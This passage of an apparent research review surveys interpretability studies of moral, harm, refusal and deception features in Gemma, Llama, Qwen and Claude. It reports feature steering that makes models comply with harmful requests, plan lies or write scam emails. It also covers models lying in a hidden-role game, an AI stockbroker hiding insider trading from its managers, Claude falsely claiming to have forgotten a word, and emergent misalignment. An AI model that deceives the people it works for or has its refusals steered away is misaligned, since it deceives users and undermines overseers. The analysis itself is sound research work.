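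In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, Yeo, Prakash and colleagues (2025) found that features from the published Gemma Scope and Llama Scope suites causally affect refusal in the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. They took the ten features closest to the refusal direction at each layer, then kept the 20 with the largest estimated effects on the first word of the reply. Reversing the sign of those features made both models comply with harmful requests. Because the researchers selected the features on the test prompts, the result shows that suitable features exist but doesn't show that one fixed set would work on new requests.

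They also separated features shared by all seven kinds of harm they studied from those specific to some, such as violence or drugs. Suppressing the harm features lowered the probability that the model would open with "I", as in "I cannot help with that", by 0.71 in Gemma and 0.37 in Llama, compared with 0.06 and 0.04 for random features. Some harm features from base dictionaries therefore affect what a chat model does, which is much stronger evidence than a label on a feature page.

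These results don't contradict the Qwen experiment, because a dictionary can contain useful harm features and still lack a clean one for refusal. Dictionary size may also matter, because a rare concept is more likely to get its own feature in a larger dictionary. Yeo and colleagues' Gemma dictionaries have about twice as many features as the Qwen ones, though their Llama dictionaries have the same number.

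### Adding conversations and harmful requests to the training text

Researchers now often train dictionaries on a mix of pretraining text and chat data. The dictionaries in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) cover all 32 layers of Llama 3.1 8B and were trained on 64% Pile text, 35% LMSYS conversations and 1% examples from research on misaligned models. This mix should preserve the features for moral topics and allow features for requests and refusals to form. It does not guarantee good detection, since chat data closed only about half the gap between dictionaries and a linear probe in the harmful-intent study by Smith and colleagues.

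*Data-Efficient LLM Safety Alignment Guided by Interpretable Features* (2026) adapts a dictionary to safety text. Half of the training data came from 51 public collections of harmful requests, jailbreaks and similar material. On one test collection, the adapted dictionary had 58,729 features that met the paper's criterion for safety features, compared with 54,390 for Llama Scope. On a second, the counts were 34,367 and 30,861.

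These gains of 8% and 11% are hard to interpret. Both test collections were also among the training sources, so they favour the adapted dictionary. The criterion for a safety feature must also be very broad, since 54,390 of Llama Scope's 131,072 features (41%) meet it. A larger count doesn't show that the adapted dictionary represents any one harm better.

All the concept-level tests here concern refusal or harmful requests, but similar tests would work for cruelty or unfairness. Yu and colleagues already have scenarios for five moral foundations and concept vectors for the Llama 3.1 8B chat model. Someone could pass the model's activations on those scenarios through Llama Scope, recompute each vector from the reconstructions, and compare it with the original. A cosine similarity near 1 for fairness would justify using the base dictionary to study fairness in the chat model. At 0.5, three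 quarters of the recomputed vector's squared length would be orthogonal to the original, even if the average loss were low.

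## How chat training changes moral features

Chat training could leave a moral concept unchanged, change how the model represents it, or add one the base model lacked. Reconstruction tests can't distinguish between these outcomes because they measure how well a dictionary describes the model's activity as a whole. The broadest comparison for moral concepts comes from Yu and colleagues, who ran the same scenarios and Reddit posts through seven base models and their chat versions. The models were two sizes of Llama 3.1, three sizes of Qwen2.5, Qwen3 30B and Mistral 7B.

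### Measuring how well a model separates moral posts

To compare models, Yu and colleagues took the posts' scores along each concept vector and measured the separation between posts about the foundation and non-moral posts as

$$\widetilde{W}_1 = \frac{W_1}{\sigma_{\text{pooled}}}.$$

Here $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the scores in one group would have to move to match those in the other. Dividing by $\sigma_{\text{pooled}}$, the standard deviation within the groups, makes models comparable even if their activity differs greatly in size. Suppose three posts about care score 2, 3 and 7, and three non-moral posts score 1, 2 and 3. Paired in order, the scores differ by 1, 1 and 4, so $W_1$ is the average, 2. The pooled standard deviation is also 2, so the separation is 1.

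All five foundations were separable in all seven base models, with values from 0.16 to 0.71. Yu and colleagues conclude that moral distinctions form when a model learns to predict text, and that later training modifies them.

This is plausible, but the smallest values are weak evidence. The researchers reported only the best layer, as in the steering experiment, and here they chose it from the layers where the moral posts scored higher. Shuffling the labels on the posts and choosing the best layer again would show how much separation to expect by chance.

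### Changes in different model families

Chat training had no uniform effect on separation:

| Model | Change in separation after chat training |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | care up by 0.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | no foundation changed by more than 0.14 |
| Mistral 7B | sanctity up by 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | all five foundations down, by 0.09 to 0.34 |

The larger Qwen2.5 models and Qwen3 30B had milder changes, mostly decreases. Yu and colleagues didn't test Gemma, and these results are weak evidence of how chat training would affect it, because the developers used different data and methods.

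The researchers measured each change at the layer where the base model's separation was largest. This puts the chat model at a disadvantage, because a layer chosen for an unusually high value in one model will tend to have a lower value in another. Llama's increase for care is therefore more convincing than Qwen's decreases. The choice of layer probably doesn't explain all of Qwen's decreases, though, because the Qwen2.5 chat models typically had lower or similar separation even at their own best layers. The direction of the change was the same in 30 of 35 cases when they used AUC instead.

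Chat training could change what a concept vector represents without changing how well it separates Reddit posts. For example, the care vector might mostly reflect physical injury in the base model and insults in the chat model. Comparing the two vectors by cosine similarity would help to detect such a change.

Chat training also changed how strongly the vectors could steer answers to the moral questionnaire. In Llama 3.1 8B, the slope rose from 0.41 to 1.42 points per unit of steering strength. At the strongest setting, 0.2, steering moved answers by about 0.08 points in the base model and 0.28 in the chat model. In the four Qwen models, by contrast, the base versions were two to four times easier to steer than the chat versions. Llama's slope may have risen because the chat model was trained to answer questions, so the same internal change has more effect on its answers. The rise doesn't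 necessarily mean that its moral concepts became stronger.

### Reversed directions in Llama

At some layers the vectors pointed the wrong way, with the median moral post scoring below the median non-moral post. Averaged over the five foundations, the share of such layers fell from 33% in the base model to 4% in the chat model for Llama 3.1 8B, and from 25% to 3% for the 70B model. The other families changed much less.

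Yu and colleagues interpret the fall in reversals as a sign that training made Llama's moral directions more consistent. Part of the fall may simply be due to training strengthening a weak signal. When the two groups of posts have almost the same scores, chance largely decides which median is higher, so any training that separated the scores would remove reversals. In the 8B base model, for example, the separation for loyalty was close to zero in the late layers. But the 70B model had a similar fall in reversals with little change in separation at its best layers, so most of its improvement must have been in other layers.

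The vectors come from one-sentence scenarios and the test uses Reddit posts, so a reversal means that whatever distinguishes the scenarios doesn't carry over to the posts, not that the model confuses right with wrong. Fairness still had reversals in the 8B chat model. If all of the remaining six or so reversals were for fairness, its vector would point the wrong way at about a fifth of the layers.

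Fairness in this model was also close to loyalty and authority. When Yu and colleagues compared posts about different foundations, each pair of these three had a separation of 0.29 or less. They suggest that training may draw the three together by rewarding compliance. A feature that seems to represent fairness in the chat model could therefore represent rules or institutions instead, so a test should include unfair acts that break no rule.

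### From fairness and loyalty to care and sanctity

Yu and colleagues also matched features to the concept vectors in Llama 3.1 8B. The closest matches were for fairness and loyalty in the base model, and for care and sanctity in the chat model. They attribute the change to chat training, which they say shifts the model's "internal moral hierarchy".

However, the base and chat models had different dictionaries. The base model's dictionary came from Llama Scope, which was trained on SlimPajama with the TopK rule. The chat model's dictionary was trained on a mixture of pretraining text and conversations with BatchTopK, which keeps the highest strengths across a whole batch of tokens. One token might therefore have 90 active features and another 40, as long as the average meets the target. The model, the training text and the activation rule all differed, and any of them could have changed which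 foundations had close matches.

The training text is a particularly likely cause. The conversations used to train the chat dictionary came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, which is also the source of the graphic descriptions of crime in Goodfire's dictionaries. A dictionary trained on such text will probably have more features for suffering, sex and bodily disgust, which are close to the care and sanctity foundations. It could therefore match those foundations better even if the model's moral concepts had not changed.

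Swapping the dictionaries would be a simple check. The similarity calculation needs only the concept vectors and the decoder directions, so one could compare Llama Scope's features with the chat model's vectors, and the chat dictionary's features with the base model's vectors. If Llama Scope's features still matched fairness and loyalty best, the shift would come mainly from the dictionaries. If they now matched care and sanctity best, the difference between the models would explain it better.

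The results that use no dictionary support only the chat-model half of the claimed shift. Care became easier to separate in the 8B model after chat training, and care and sanctity had the largest distances between moral and non-moral posts in the chat model, before dividing by the spread. In the base model, the fairness vector pointed the wrong way in the final layers, where its distance was largest, and the loyalty vector was unstable. It would be odd if fairness and loyalty were the base model's clearest moral concepts. Their close matches in Llama Scope may instead reflect something else in the vectors, such as the settings of the scenarios.

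### How a crosscoder compares two models

A crosscoder avoids the problem of mismatched dictionaries by learning one dictionary for both models. Lindsey and colleagues introduced the method in 2024. It runs the same text through the base and chat models and gives each feature a single activation strength $f_j$, computed from the activity of both. Each feature has two decoder directions, one for rebuilding each model's activity:

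$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}.$$

If a feature helps to rebuild both models' activity, both of its directions should have a substantial length. If it helps only with the chat model, its base direction should shrink towards zero. Researchers summarise this with a score from 0 to 1:

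$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert}{\max\left(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}}\rVert,\ \lVert d_j^{\text{base}}\rVert\right)}\right).$$

Features that score from 0.4 to 0.6 count as shared between the base and chat models, those above 0.9 as chat-only, and those below 0.1 as base-only. A cruelty feature with length 1 in both models scores 0.5, so it counts as shared. A feature for declining a request, with length 1 in the chat model and 0.05 in the base model, scores 0.975, so it counts as chat-only.

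### Features that only seemed to be new

Minder, Dumas and colleagues showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) that the original crosscoder training method produces many false chat-only features. This method penalises each feature by its strength multiplied by the summed lengths of its two directions, which causes two errors.

The first error affects concepts that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a feature for requests to do harm should contribute 1.0 to the chat model's activity and 0.1 to the base model's. In a simplified version of the loss, with squared errors and a penalty of 0.3 per unit of length, the best chat contribution is 0.85. The best base contribution is exactly zero, because reproducing the 0.1 would reduce the error by at most 0.01 but add 0.03 in penalty. The feature then scores 1, as it would if the base model didn't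 represent the concept at all.

The second error splits a shared concept in two. The crosscoder can represent cruelty with one shared feature, or with a chat-only feature and a base-only feature that are active on the same text. At equal strength, the shared feature has a length of 1 in both models, while each separate feature has a length of 1 in its own model and 0 in the other. The total penalty is 2 in both cases, so training doesn't favor the shared feature. Someone looking at the chat-only feature would wrongly conclude that chat training had created a concept of cruelty.

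To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues tested how well each chat-only feature's direction could help rebuild the base model's activity. They found the multiplier $\beta$ that gives the best fit:

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\lVert \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\rVert^2.$$

Dividing the base model's multiplier by the chat model's gives a ratio near 0 for a feature specific to the chat model and near 1 for one equally present in both. The researchers also calculated the ratio separately for what the crosscoder reconstructed and what it missed. A high ratio in the reconstructed part suggests that the concept is split across features, and a high ratio in the missed part suggests that crosscoder training wrongly shrank the feature's base-model direction.

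They trained two crosscoders on layer 13 of Gemma 2 2B and its chat version, using web text and conversations. The crosscoder with the original penalty produced 3,176 chat-only features, most of which failed these checks. The other used BatchTopK, which limits the number of active features without penalising the lengths of their directions. It produced fewer chat-only features, but most of them passed. BatchTopK also discourages splitting, because two features take up more of the limit than one. The researchers report similar effects in Llama 3 chat models.

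They then tested whether the chat-only features affect what the model writes. They added features' chat contributions to the base model's activations at layer 13, passed the result through the rest of the chat model, and measured how far the predictions were from the chat model's own. Of the top 3,176 BatchTopK features, the half with the highest $\Delta$ closed 50% of the gap for tokens 2 to 10 of the reply, and the other half closed 6%. The $\Delta$ score therefore identifies features that matter for chat behaviour, at least as a group.

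### What the chat-only features respond to

Minder and colleagues describe several chat-only features from the BatchTopK crosscoder:

| Feature | What it responds to |
|---|---|
| 70149 | requests for harmful instructions |
| 20384 | unethical content based on stereotypes |
| 14350 | false statements by the user |
| 2138 | questions about personal experiences, emotions and preferences, especially Gemma's own |

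They also found more features for different refusal triggers, and features for jokes, requests to rewrite text and the length of reply a user wants. Nearly all of these concern what the user is asking for or how the model should reply. This fits earlier evidence from Qwen, where only a dictionary trained on conversations had a clean feature for the end of a harmful request. In Gemma, 40% of the chat-only features were active mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's replies.

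Feature 20384 is the closest to a moral concept. It reached a strength of 47.9 on a message expressing dislike of French people and was inactive on "How to build a bomb?", so the chat model seems to represent prejudice and dangerous requests separately. But two messages can't show whether the feature represents prejudice specifically or hostility in general. A better test would add insults aimed at one person, and neutral or friendly remarks about the French. The causal test doesn't settle this either, because it covered large groups of features.

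None of the features that Minder and colleagues highlight represents cruelty, fairness or wrongdoing in general. The shared features may include these concepts, but the researchers mostly studied chat-only features, so their work doesn't show which moral concepts persisted through chat training.

The method can also miss moral features that belong only to the chat model. BatchTopK favours shared features because they help to rebuild both models at once. In the paper's example, it selects a shared feature that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model over a chat-only feature that reduces it by 1.0 in one. A version that chose features for each model separately found more chat-only features, but the extra ones were affected by the splitting error. Over whole replies, the part of the chat model's activity that the crosscoder failed to rebuild accounted for at least as much of the behavioural difference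 between the two models as the part it captured.

A chat-only feature may represent a concept the base model already had. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that a crosscoder can't distinguish a concept learned in chat training from an old one that has become active in new contexts. For example, the base model might represent a request for help with a crime when it reads dialogue in a novel. If chat training made the same direction active whenever a user asked for such help, the crosscoder could assign those new activations to a chat-only feature. Reuse of an old concept is more plausible for refusal because Galichin and colleagues were able to control the same chat model's refusals with features from a base-model dictionary.

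Minder and colleagues released their crosscoders, so someone could use them to study moral concepts directly. Running the moral foundations scenarios and the breaches of convention through both Gemma models would show which features are more active on each foundation. The $\Delta$ scores of those features would show whether care or fairness relies mostly on shared features. This would also avoid the mismatch between dictionaries that makes the Llama result hard to interpret.

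### Paired dictionaries for Gemma 3

Gemma Scope 2 also lets researchers compare base and chat models, across many more layers and model sizes. McDougall and colleagues trained each chat dictionary from its base counterpart, partly to make the two directly comparable. They cite earlier work suggesting that most features can be kept when a dictionary is transferred from a base model to its chat version. The suite also includes crosscoders, but these connect several layers of one model rather than two models.

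Feature 500 in one of these chat dictionaries began as feature 500 in its base counterpart. To see how a cruelty feature changed, a researcher could calculate the cosine similarity between its old and new decoder directions, compare the words it promotes, and check whether it still activates on the same passages. With two independently trained dictionaries, the researcher would first have to match the features, and many would have no counterpart.

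Comparing a base dictionary with its chat counterpart still doesn't isolate the effect of chat training on the model. The chat dictionary was trained on a different model's activity and on different text, so a cruelty feature may have changed because conversations contain different examples of cruelty than web pages do. The missing control is a copy of the base dictionary trained further on the base model's activity, using the same conversations. If the cruelty feature changed as much in that copy, the difference in text would be enough to explain the change.

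Lack of change can be misleading too, because the extra training barely adjusts a feature on text where it is inactive. If torture hardly ever comes up in the conversations, the torture feature will keep almost the same direction whether or not the chat model still uses it, so a similarity of 0.99 would not show that it does. A claim that a moral feature persisted also needs evidence that the feature is active on relevant text in the chat model and that removing it changes the model's answers.

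McDougall and colleagues don't report such a comparison for moral features, but they list what fine-tuning does to a model's internals among the open problems the suite could help with. It is unclear whether anyone has since compared moral features across one of these pairs. A reasonable first step would be to run the moral foundations scenarios at the four recommended layers, where the suite also includes some dictionaries trained from different random starting values. A change in fairness features that recurred across those dictionaries would be less likely to be an accident of how one dictionary was trained.

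## Comparison with the features Anthropic reported

In 2024, Anthropic published a long list of morally relevant features from its closed model Claude 3 Sonnet, which raises the question of whether Gemma and Llama have them too. *Scaling Monosemanticity* describes three dictionaries for the residual stream at Claude's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. About 65% of the features in the largest dictionary were dead, leaving roughly 12 million live ones, about twelve times as many features as the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries contain. Claude 3 Sonnet is a chat model, but the dictionaries' training text included no conversations in its chat format.

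The list includes features for racist views, slurs, gender stereotypes, people deceiving others, friends betraying each other, scam emails and the desire to seize power. Anthropic's researchers steered Claude with a few of them by fixing a feature's strength at a multiple of its highest recorded value. With a secrecy feature at five times that value, Claude planned in its private notes to lie to the user. The scam feature led it to write a scam email that it would normally refuse. With a feature for hatred and slurs at 20 times its highest value, Claude alternated between racist abuse and condemning itself for it.

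For most of the listed features, the published evidence is only a short description, usually written by Claude, and some example passages. The headings are also imprecise. For example, a feature for drug-related harm, credit card theft and sexual exploitation appears under "power-seeking behavior". Anthropic checked in detail how well descriptions fit the text for four features: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain science, tourist attractions and transport. Claude 3 Opus rated about 1,000 activations of each. Comparing a Neuronpedia label with Anthropic's list therefore usually means comparing one automated label with another.

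### What counts as the same concept

Two features have a label match if their descriptions are similar, an activation match if they are active on the same passages (preferably on the same tokens), and an effect match if steering with each one changes its model's answers in a similar way. A pair can have one kind of match without the others. For instance, two features labelled "betrayal" might be active on different text, one on spy novels and the other on divorce cases.

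Label matches are weak evidence partly because one feature can have several labels. *Scaling Monosemanticity* calls feature 34M/29589962 (the prefix gives the dictionary) "treacherous turns" in one place and "people exposing their true goals after a triggering event" in another. The example passages include complaints about companies that change their behaviour once they complete a takeover or dominate a market. A Neuronpedia search for either label could easily miss a feature that activates on the same complaints.

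An activation match can be measured with the correlation between the two features' strengths, $a_t$ and $b_t$, on each token $t$ of the same text:

$$r = \frac{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})(b_t - \bar{b})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2 \,\sum_t (b_t - \bar{b})^2}}.$$

Suppose a betrayal feature in one model has strengths of 0, 0, 6 and 2 on four tokens, and a feature in another model has strengths of 0, 1, 12 and 3 on the same tokens. Their scales differ, but their correlation is 0.99, so the features match closely on this text.

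Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate this for Claude, because it requires access to the model's internal activity, and the weights are not public. Outsiders can't steer Claude with its features either, so they can only compare their own steering results with the few examples that Anthropic published. Most comparisons between Claude's features and those of the open models therefore use only the features' labels.

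### Running Anthropic's passages through open models

The example passages Anthropic published allow a partial test of whether open features activate on the same text as Claude's. The passages come from the Pile and from Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages, and are coloured to show how strongly the Claude feature activates on each token. Someone could run the passages for Claude's betrayal feature through Gemma or Llama and look for open features that are active on most of them. Neuronpedia's page for the suite by He and colleagues offers this kind of search across every layer of Llama 3.1 8B, so a first attempt needs no code.

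Many of the excerpts begin or end in the middle of a word, and a feature that depends on earlier context might not be active on such a short piece. Finding the full document in the Pile would supply that context. The passages for Anthropic's other features could serve as controls. Fewer than 300 of Claude's features are active on an average token, so the betrayal feature is probably inactive on most of these passages. An open feature that was active on 16 of 20 betrayal passages and 2 of 100 controls would be a good candidate. If it was active on 60 of the controls, it would more likely represent dialogue or some other common property.

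Even a good result would show only that the open feature is active on passages that activate Claude's feature. The open feature might also be active on thousands of passages about ordinary business rivalry, and an outsider could not check whether Claude's feature is active on those too. The test is also biased towards clear cases if it uses only the 20 passages that activate Claude's feature most strongly. Using the larger sample in Anthropic's feature browser, which includes weaker activations, would make the test harder to pass.

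### Whether different models learn matching features

Researchers can measure activation matches between open models directly because they can run the models side by side. In *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024) paired each feature in one dictionary with the most correlated feature in another. They then tested whether the decoder directions of the paired features were arranged similarly in both models. Their main measure, which ranges from 0 to 1, finds the combinations of directions that agree best across the two sets.

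The score was 0.70 between layer 11 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 21 of Gemma 2 9B, compared with 0.009 for randomly paired features. It was 0.3 between the Llama 3 8B chat model and the Llama 3.1 8B base model at layer 25, which is lower than might be expected for such closely related models. Late layers also scored lower in the other model families. The two Llama dictionaries also differed in width and activation rule, which could have lowered the score.

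These scores cover only the features left after heavy filtering. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded to punctuation or shared no keyword among their top tokens, and cases where several features matched the same one. This typically left about 20% of the pairs, and only 7% for Llama. They also compared groups of features for particular subjects, but did not test a moral category. Emotion features matched well between the first Gemma 2B and Gemma 2 2B, scoring 0.60 against 0.12 for random pairs.

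The text sample was also too small for many moral features. The Gemma sample had 22,500 tokens, so an ethics feature with a density of 0.054%, like the one at layer 2 of Gemma 2 2B, would be active on only about 12 of them. A correlation based on 12 tokens could easily be high or low by chance.

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) cites findings that dictionaries of different widths do not converge on one basic set of features. Two dictionaries trained separately on the same model can differ in most of their features, so a dictionary for Gemma will lack many of Claude's features even if both models represent all the same concepts.

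One solution is to train a single dictionary on several models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson et al., 2026) did this for four base models with about a billion parameters each, including Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all four share the same numbered features. The shared dictionary explained 96.6% as much variance as separate ones did, and its features' activations were 1.8 times as correlated across models as those of features trained separately and then matched. When the active features were selected jointly across all four models, Gemma's decoder explained 78.6% of the variance in Gemma's activity using rescaled feature strengths from Llama's encoder, compared with 82.5% using strengths from Gemma's own encoder.

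A second shared dictionary gave similar results. In *One Adapter Pair per Model* (2026), any two models reading the same text shared about 24 of their 32 most active features, an overlap of about 0.6 when measured as the number in common divided by the number in either set. A model left out of the dictionary's training did just as well. The paper's two example features respond to numbers and nationalities.

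Both methods train the models' representations to line up, so some of the agreement results from the training itself. However, Ognev and colleagues did not train for agreement in meaning, and their shared labels scored about as well as labels for separate dictionaries, at least among features whose labels passed an initial clarity check. This makes it plausible that models trained on similar text share common concepts, but it is less informative about rare or contested moral concepts.

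An effect match is also possible between open models. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, trained a joint dictionary of 131,072 features on the Llama 3.1 8B chat model and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. They computed a vector for flattering the user from Llama's activity, found the shared features closest to it, and averaged those features' directions in Qwen. Steering Qwen with this average made it flatter users much as Llama did. No single feature closely matched the vector. The highest cosine similarity was 0.38, and it was 0.35 for a similar vector for "evil" behaviour.

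They also reserved some features for each model alone, to show differences between the two. When they increased the strength of one of Llama's features, the model asserted American superiority. Anthropic's list also includes a feature for American exceptionalism, so Llama may share with Claude a concept that works differently in Qwen. This comparison with Claude is based only on the feature's label, because Anthropic published no steering result for it.

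### Deception features in a game of lying

Several of Anthropic's features concern deception, and open dictionaries have features with similar labels. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) examined what such features do when a model lies. They adapted the party game Secret Hitler, in which players belong to hidden teams. The model receives the rules and an invented history of the game up to the sixth round. The model plays the leader of the Fascist side and wins if the other players elect it president. Two of the other players demand to know whether the model is a Liberal or a Fascist. The rules forbid lying, but nobody enforces them, and the prompt tells the model to play "ruthlessly to win".

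All 38 models in the study, including versions of Gemma, Llama, Claude, GPT and Qwen, claimed to be on the other side at least once. All six models tested on a version about snails and slugs, which has no political parties, also lied. Each model had between two and 30 trials, and the standard of lying at least once is easy to meet. A model that lied a tenth of the time would have a 96% chance of meeting it in 30 trials. The paper reports the lowest rate for Grok 3, with two lies in ten trials, but according to a note elsewhere, only two of the ten Grok trials survived. Still, the researchers had plenty of examples of lying, which were all they needed to test the features.

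For Gemma, they searched the labels of 16,000-feature Gemma Scope dictionaries for words such as "deception" and "manipulation", then checked whether the features were active during lies. They report the following results:

| Feature | Automated label | Activity during the lies |
|---|---|---|
| 5665 | secrecy in interactions | reliably active |
| 14971 | deception and betrayal | mostly inactive |
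| 1741 | falsehoods in political speech | mostly inactive |
| 6442 | deception and manipulation | mostly inactive |
| 10248 | misinformation in news contexts | mostly inactive |

The paper gives no activation rates. It also doesn't name the layer, so nobody can look these features up by number alone. An appendix describes features 14971 and 1741 as "consistently flagged". This contradicts the main text if it means the features were active, but it could refer to the keyword search.

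The Llama experiment tested steering, not whether features were active. DeLeeuw and colleagues used Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B. They call it LlamaScope, but it is unrelated to the Fudan suite. They hand-picked more than 100 features, most with labels about deception, lying, scheming or identity, and set them to their minimum or maximum while the model played the snail game. No feature labelled as deception stopped the model from lying when set to its minimum. A banana feature could stop the model from mentioning bananas, so the steering tool worked.

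An appendix lists three exceptions. Suppressing three features at once occasionally prevented the lie but badly damaged the model's writing. Raising a feature for linking words in formal declarations produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies. Raising a feature labelled "People falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie in response to prompts it normally answered honestly. This last result is the closest to Anthropic's experiment with the secrecy feature, but the paper doesn't report how often the model lied.

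The researchers had more success with unlabelled features. They gave a Llama 70B model 149 prompts that offered a chance to trade on inside information, and plots of its feature activations roughly separated the replies that made the trade from those that refused. In a parallel analysis of the 8B dictionary, the features that differed most between the two groups concerned quantities in structured data, securities regulation, financial transactions and trading code. These differences may only reflect the content of the replies, since a reply that places an order contains quantities and a refusal is more likely to mention regulations. The paper also does not report accuracy on new prompts.

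### Why the deception features were mostly inactive

The labels could accurately describe a topic and still be useless for catching lies. The sentence "I am a Liberal" doesn't mention deception, and it is a lie only because of the role the model received earlier. There is no reason to expect a feature for misinformation in the news to be active on it. *Scaling Monosemanticity* makes a similar distinction between knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying.

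However, the prompt does discuss deception, including a rule against it in official speeches, so a feature for deception as a topic should be active there. DeLeeuw and colleagues don't report activity on the prompt and the reply separately. Separate results would help show whether feature 14971 is mislabeled. If it was inactive even on the rule about deception, its label is probably wrong. If it was active on the rule but not on the lie, the label may be fine as a description of the topic of deception, rather than the act of lying.

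The secrecy feature needs the same check. The whole game is about hidden roles, so the feature could be active whether or not the model lies. A good control would give the model the same game history but make it a Liberal, so that "I am a Liberal" is true. Only a feature whose activation differs between the two versions could be tracking the lie.

The dictionaries could also be the problem. According to the appendix, the researchers took feature numbers from the 16,000-feature dictionaries for their first run and used "the IT version" in later testing. If they looked up the numbers in a base dictionary and then used the same numbers in a chat one, they may have been tracking unrelated features. Even if they tracked the right features, Google trained Gemma Scope's chat dictionaries on very few of the model's replies, so a feature for the model's own lies may be missing. Training a linear probe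 on true and false answers in this game would show whether Gemma's activations distinguish the two. If the probe succeeded on new games where every feature failed, the dictionary would be the likely cause.

The task may also matter, because a model told to win a game of bluffing may represent its lie as a good move or a line for a character. DeLeeuw and colleagues found most of the same features inactive on some examples from an earlier experiment, in which an AI stockbroker hid its use of inside information from its managers. This suggests the game is not the whole explanation. But the stockbroker in that experiment was GPT-4, so Gemma was processing another model's lies rather than generating its own.

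The steering failure adds less evidence than it seems to, because suppressing an inactive feature changes nothing and raising a deception feature can't reveal much when the model is already lying. A better experiment would raise features for honesty, which the researchers don't list among their categories. In Claude, raising a feature for openness and honesty corrected an untrue answer.

That Claude experiment also supports the explanation based on labels. Anthropic's researchers asked Claude to forget a word, and it falsely claimed to have done so. Just before the reply, they noticed an active feature that represented internal conflicts and dilemmas. Setting it to twice its highest recorded strength made Claude reveal the word and admit that it couldn't forget. They found this feature by reading what was active rather than by searching for "deception". Labels that describe deception as a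 topic therefore most likely explain the result in Gemma, though the experiment is reported in too little detail to rule out a fault in the dictionaries or the method.

### Matches for each concept

The table compares examples from Anthropic's list with features in Gemma and Llama. A dash means that neither the catalogue of feature pages nor the studies discussed so far contain a match. Someone may still have searched for the concept or found it.

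| Concept in Claude 3 Sonnet | Gemma | Llama | Kind of match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racist or hateful views (34M/10007592) | racism and bigotry, Gemma 2 9B (Neuronpedia); stereotypes, Gemma 2 2B chat (Minder and colleagues) | racism and racial bias, Llama 3.1 8B (Neuronpedia) | label |
| Offensive language (34M/31693159) | – | offensive language, Llama 3.3 70B chat (Neuronpedia) | label |
| Gender stereotypes (34M/13259199) | – | – | – |
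| American exceptionalism (34M/31619155) | – | Llama 3.1 8B chat (Jiralerspong and Bricken) | label, with steering in Llama only |
| Deceiving others (34M/25989927) | deception and manipulation, Gemma 2 (DeLeeuw and colleagues) | tactical deception, Llama 3.3 70B chat (DeLeeuw and colleagues) | label; steering did not stop lies |
| Betrayal (1M/671917) | deception and betrayal, Gemma 2 (DeLeeuw and colleagues) | – | label |
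| Secrecy (1M/268551) | secrecy in interactions, Gemma 2 (DeLeeuw and colleagues) | – | label |
| Scam emails (34M/15460472) | online scams, Gemma 3 27B chat (McDougall and colleagues) | – | label |
| Desire to seize power (34M/25933056) | – | – | – |
| Violence and threats (34M/27803518) | violence and abuse, Gemma 2 9B (Neuronpedia) | violence or abuse, Llama 3.1 8B (Neuronpedia) | label |
| Harm in general (no number given) | several harm features, Gemma 2 2B chat (Yeo and colleagues) | several harm features, Llama 3.1 8B chat (Yeo and colleagues) | label, and a related effect on refusals |

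None of these rows has an activation match on Anthropic's own passages, and some of the label matches are loose. For example, Anthropic's feature for racist views activates on text that expresses them, whereas the racism features in Gemma 2 9B and Llama promote words for discussing racism. A newspaper report on a discrimination case might therefore activate the open features but not Claude's.

The last row is the closest match in effect. When a user asked Claude how to make methamphetamine, a general harm feature had the largest estimated contribution to the word "cannot" at the start of its refusal. The harm features that Yeo and colleagues suppressed also contributed to refusals in Gemma and Llama. But the figure for Claude is an estimate for one prompt, while Yeo and colleagues changed whole groups of features, so the results show that harm features play a similar role in these models,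 not that the features are the same.

The gap for power-seeking may partly reflect the size of the dictionaries. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, Anthropic's researchers found that a dictionary was more likely than not to have a feature for a concept once the concept's frequency in the training text reached roughly one over the number of working features. If the same rule held for open dictionaries, a concept that came up once in 500,000 tokens would probably have no feature of its own in Llama Scope, whose wide dictionaries have 128,000 features, but could have one in the widest Gemma Scope dictionaries, which have about a million. The rule is only a rough guide here, because the researchers tested concepts with one clear name, and text can express a desire for power without using any particular word.

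The open catalogue also has features for fairness, guilt and cruelty to animals, none of which has its own entry on Anthropic's list. Claude may well have such features, since the researchers chose the list's concepts for their relevance to safety. The list is therefore a poor checklist for moral concepts in general, and someone studying fairness in Gemma or Llama would have to start from other sources, such as the scenarios that Yu and colleagues used.

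## Features for malice and misaligned character in open Llama models

OpenAI found its best-known harm feature by investigating a change in a model's behaviour. In 2025, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports the same effect after training on bad advice about health, law, money or cars. For example, a GPT-4o trained on bad car maintenance advice suggested a bank robbery and a Ponzi scheme when asked for quick ways to make money.

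OpenAI's researchers suggest that a model learns many kinds of character from its pretraining text, including malicious ones. In their account, training a model to give bad advice strengthens a malicious character because that character helps produce the advice, and the stronger character also causes other bad behaviour. If this is right, a feature for the character should become more active after this training.

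### How OpenAI found the toxic persona

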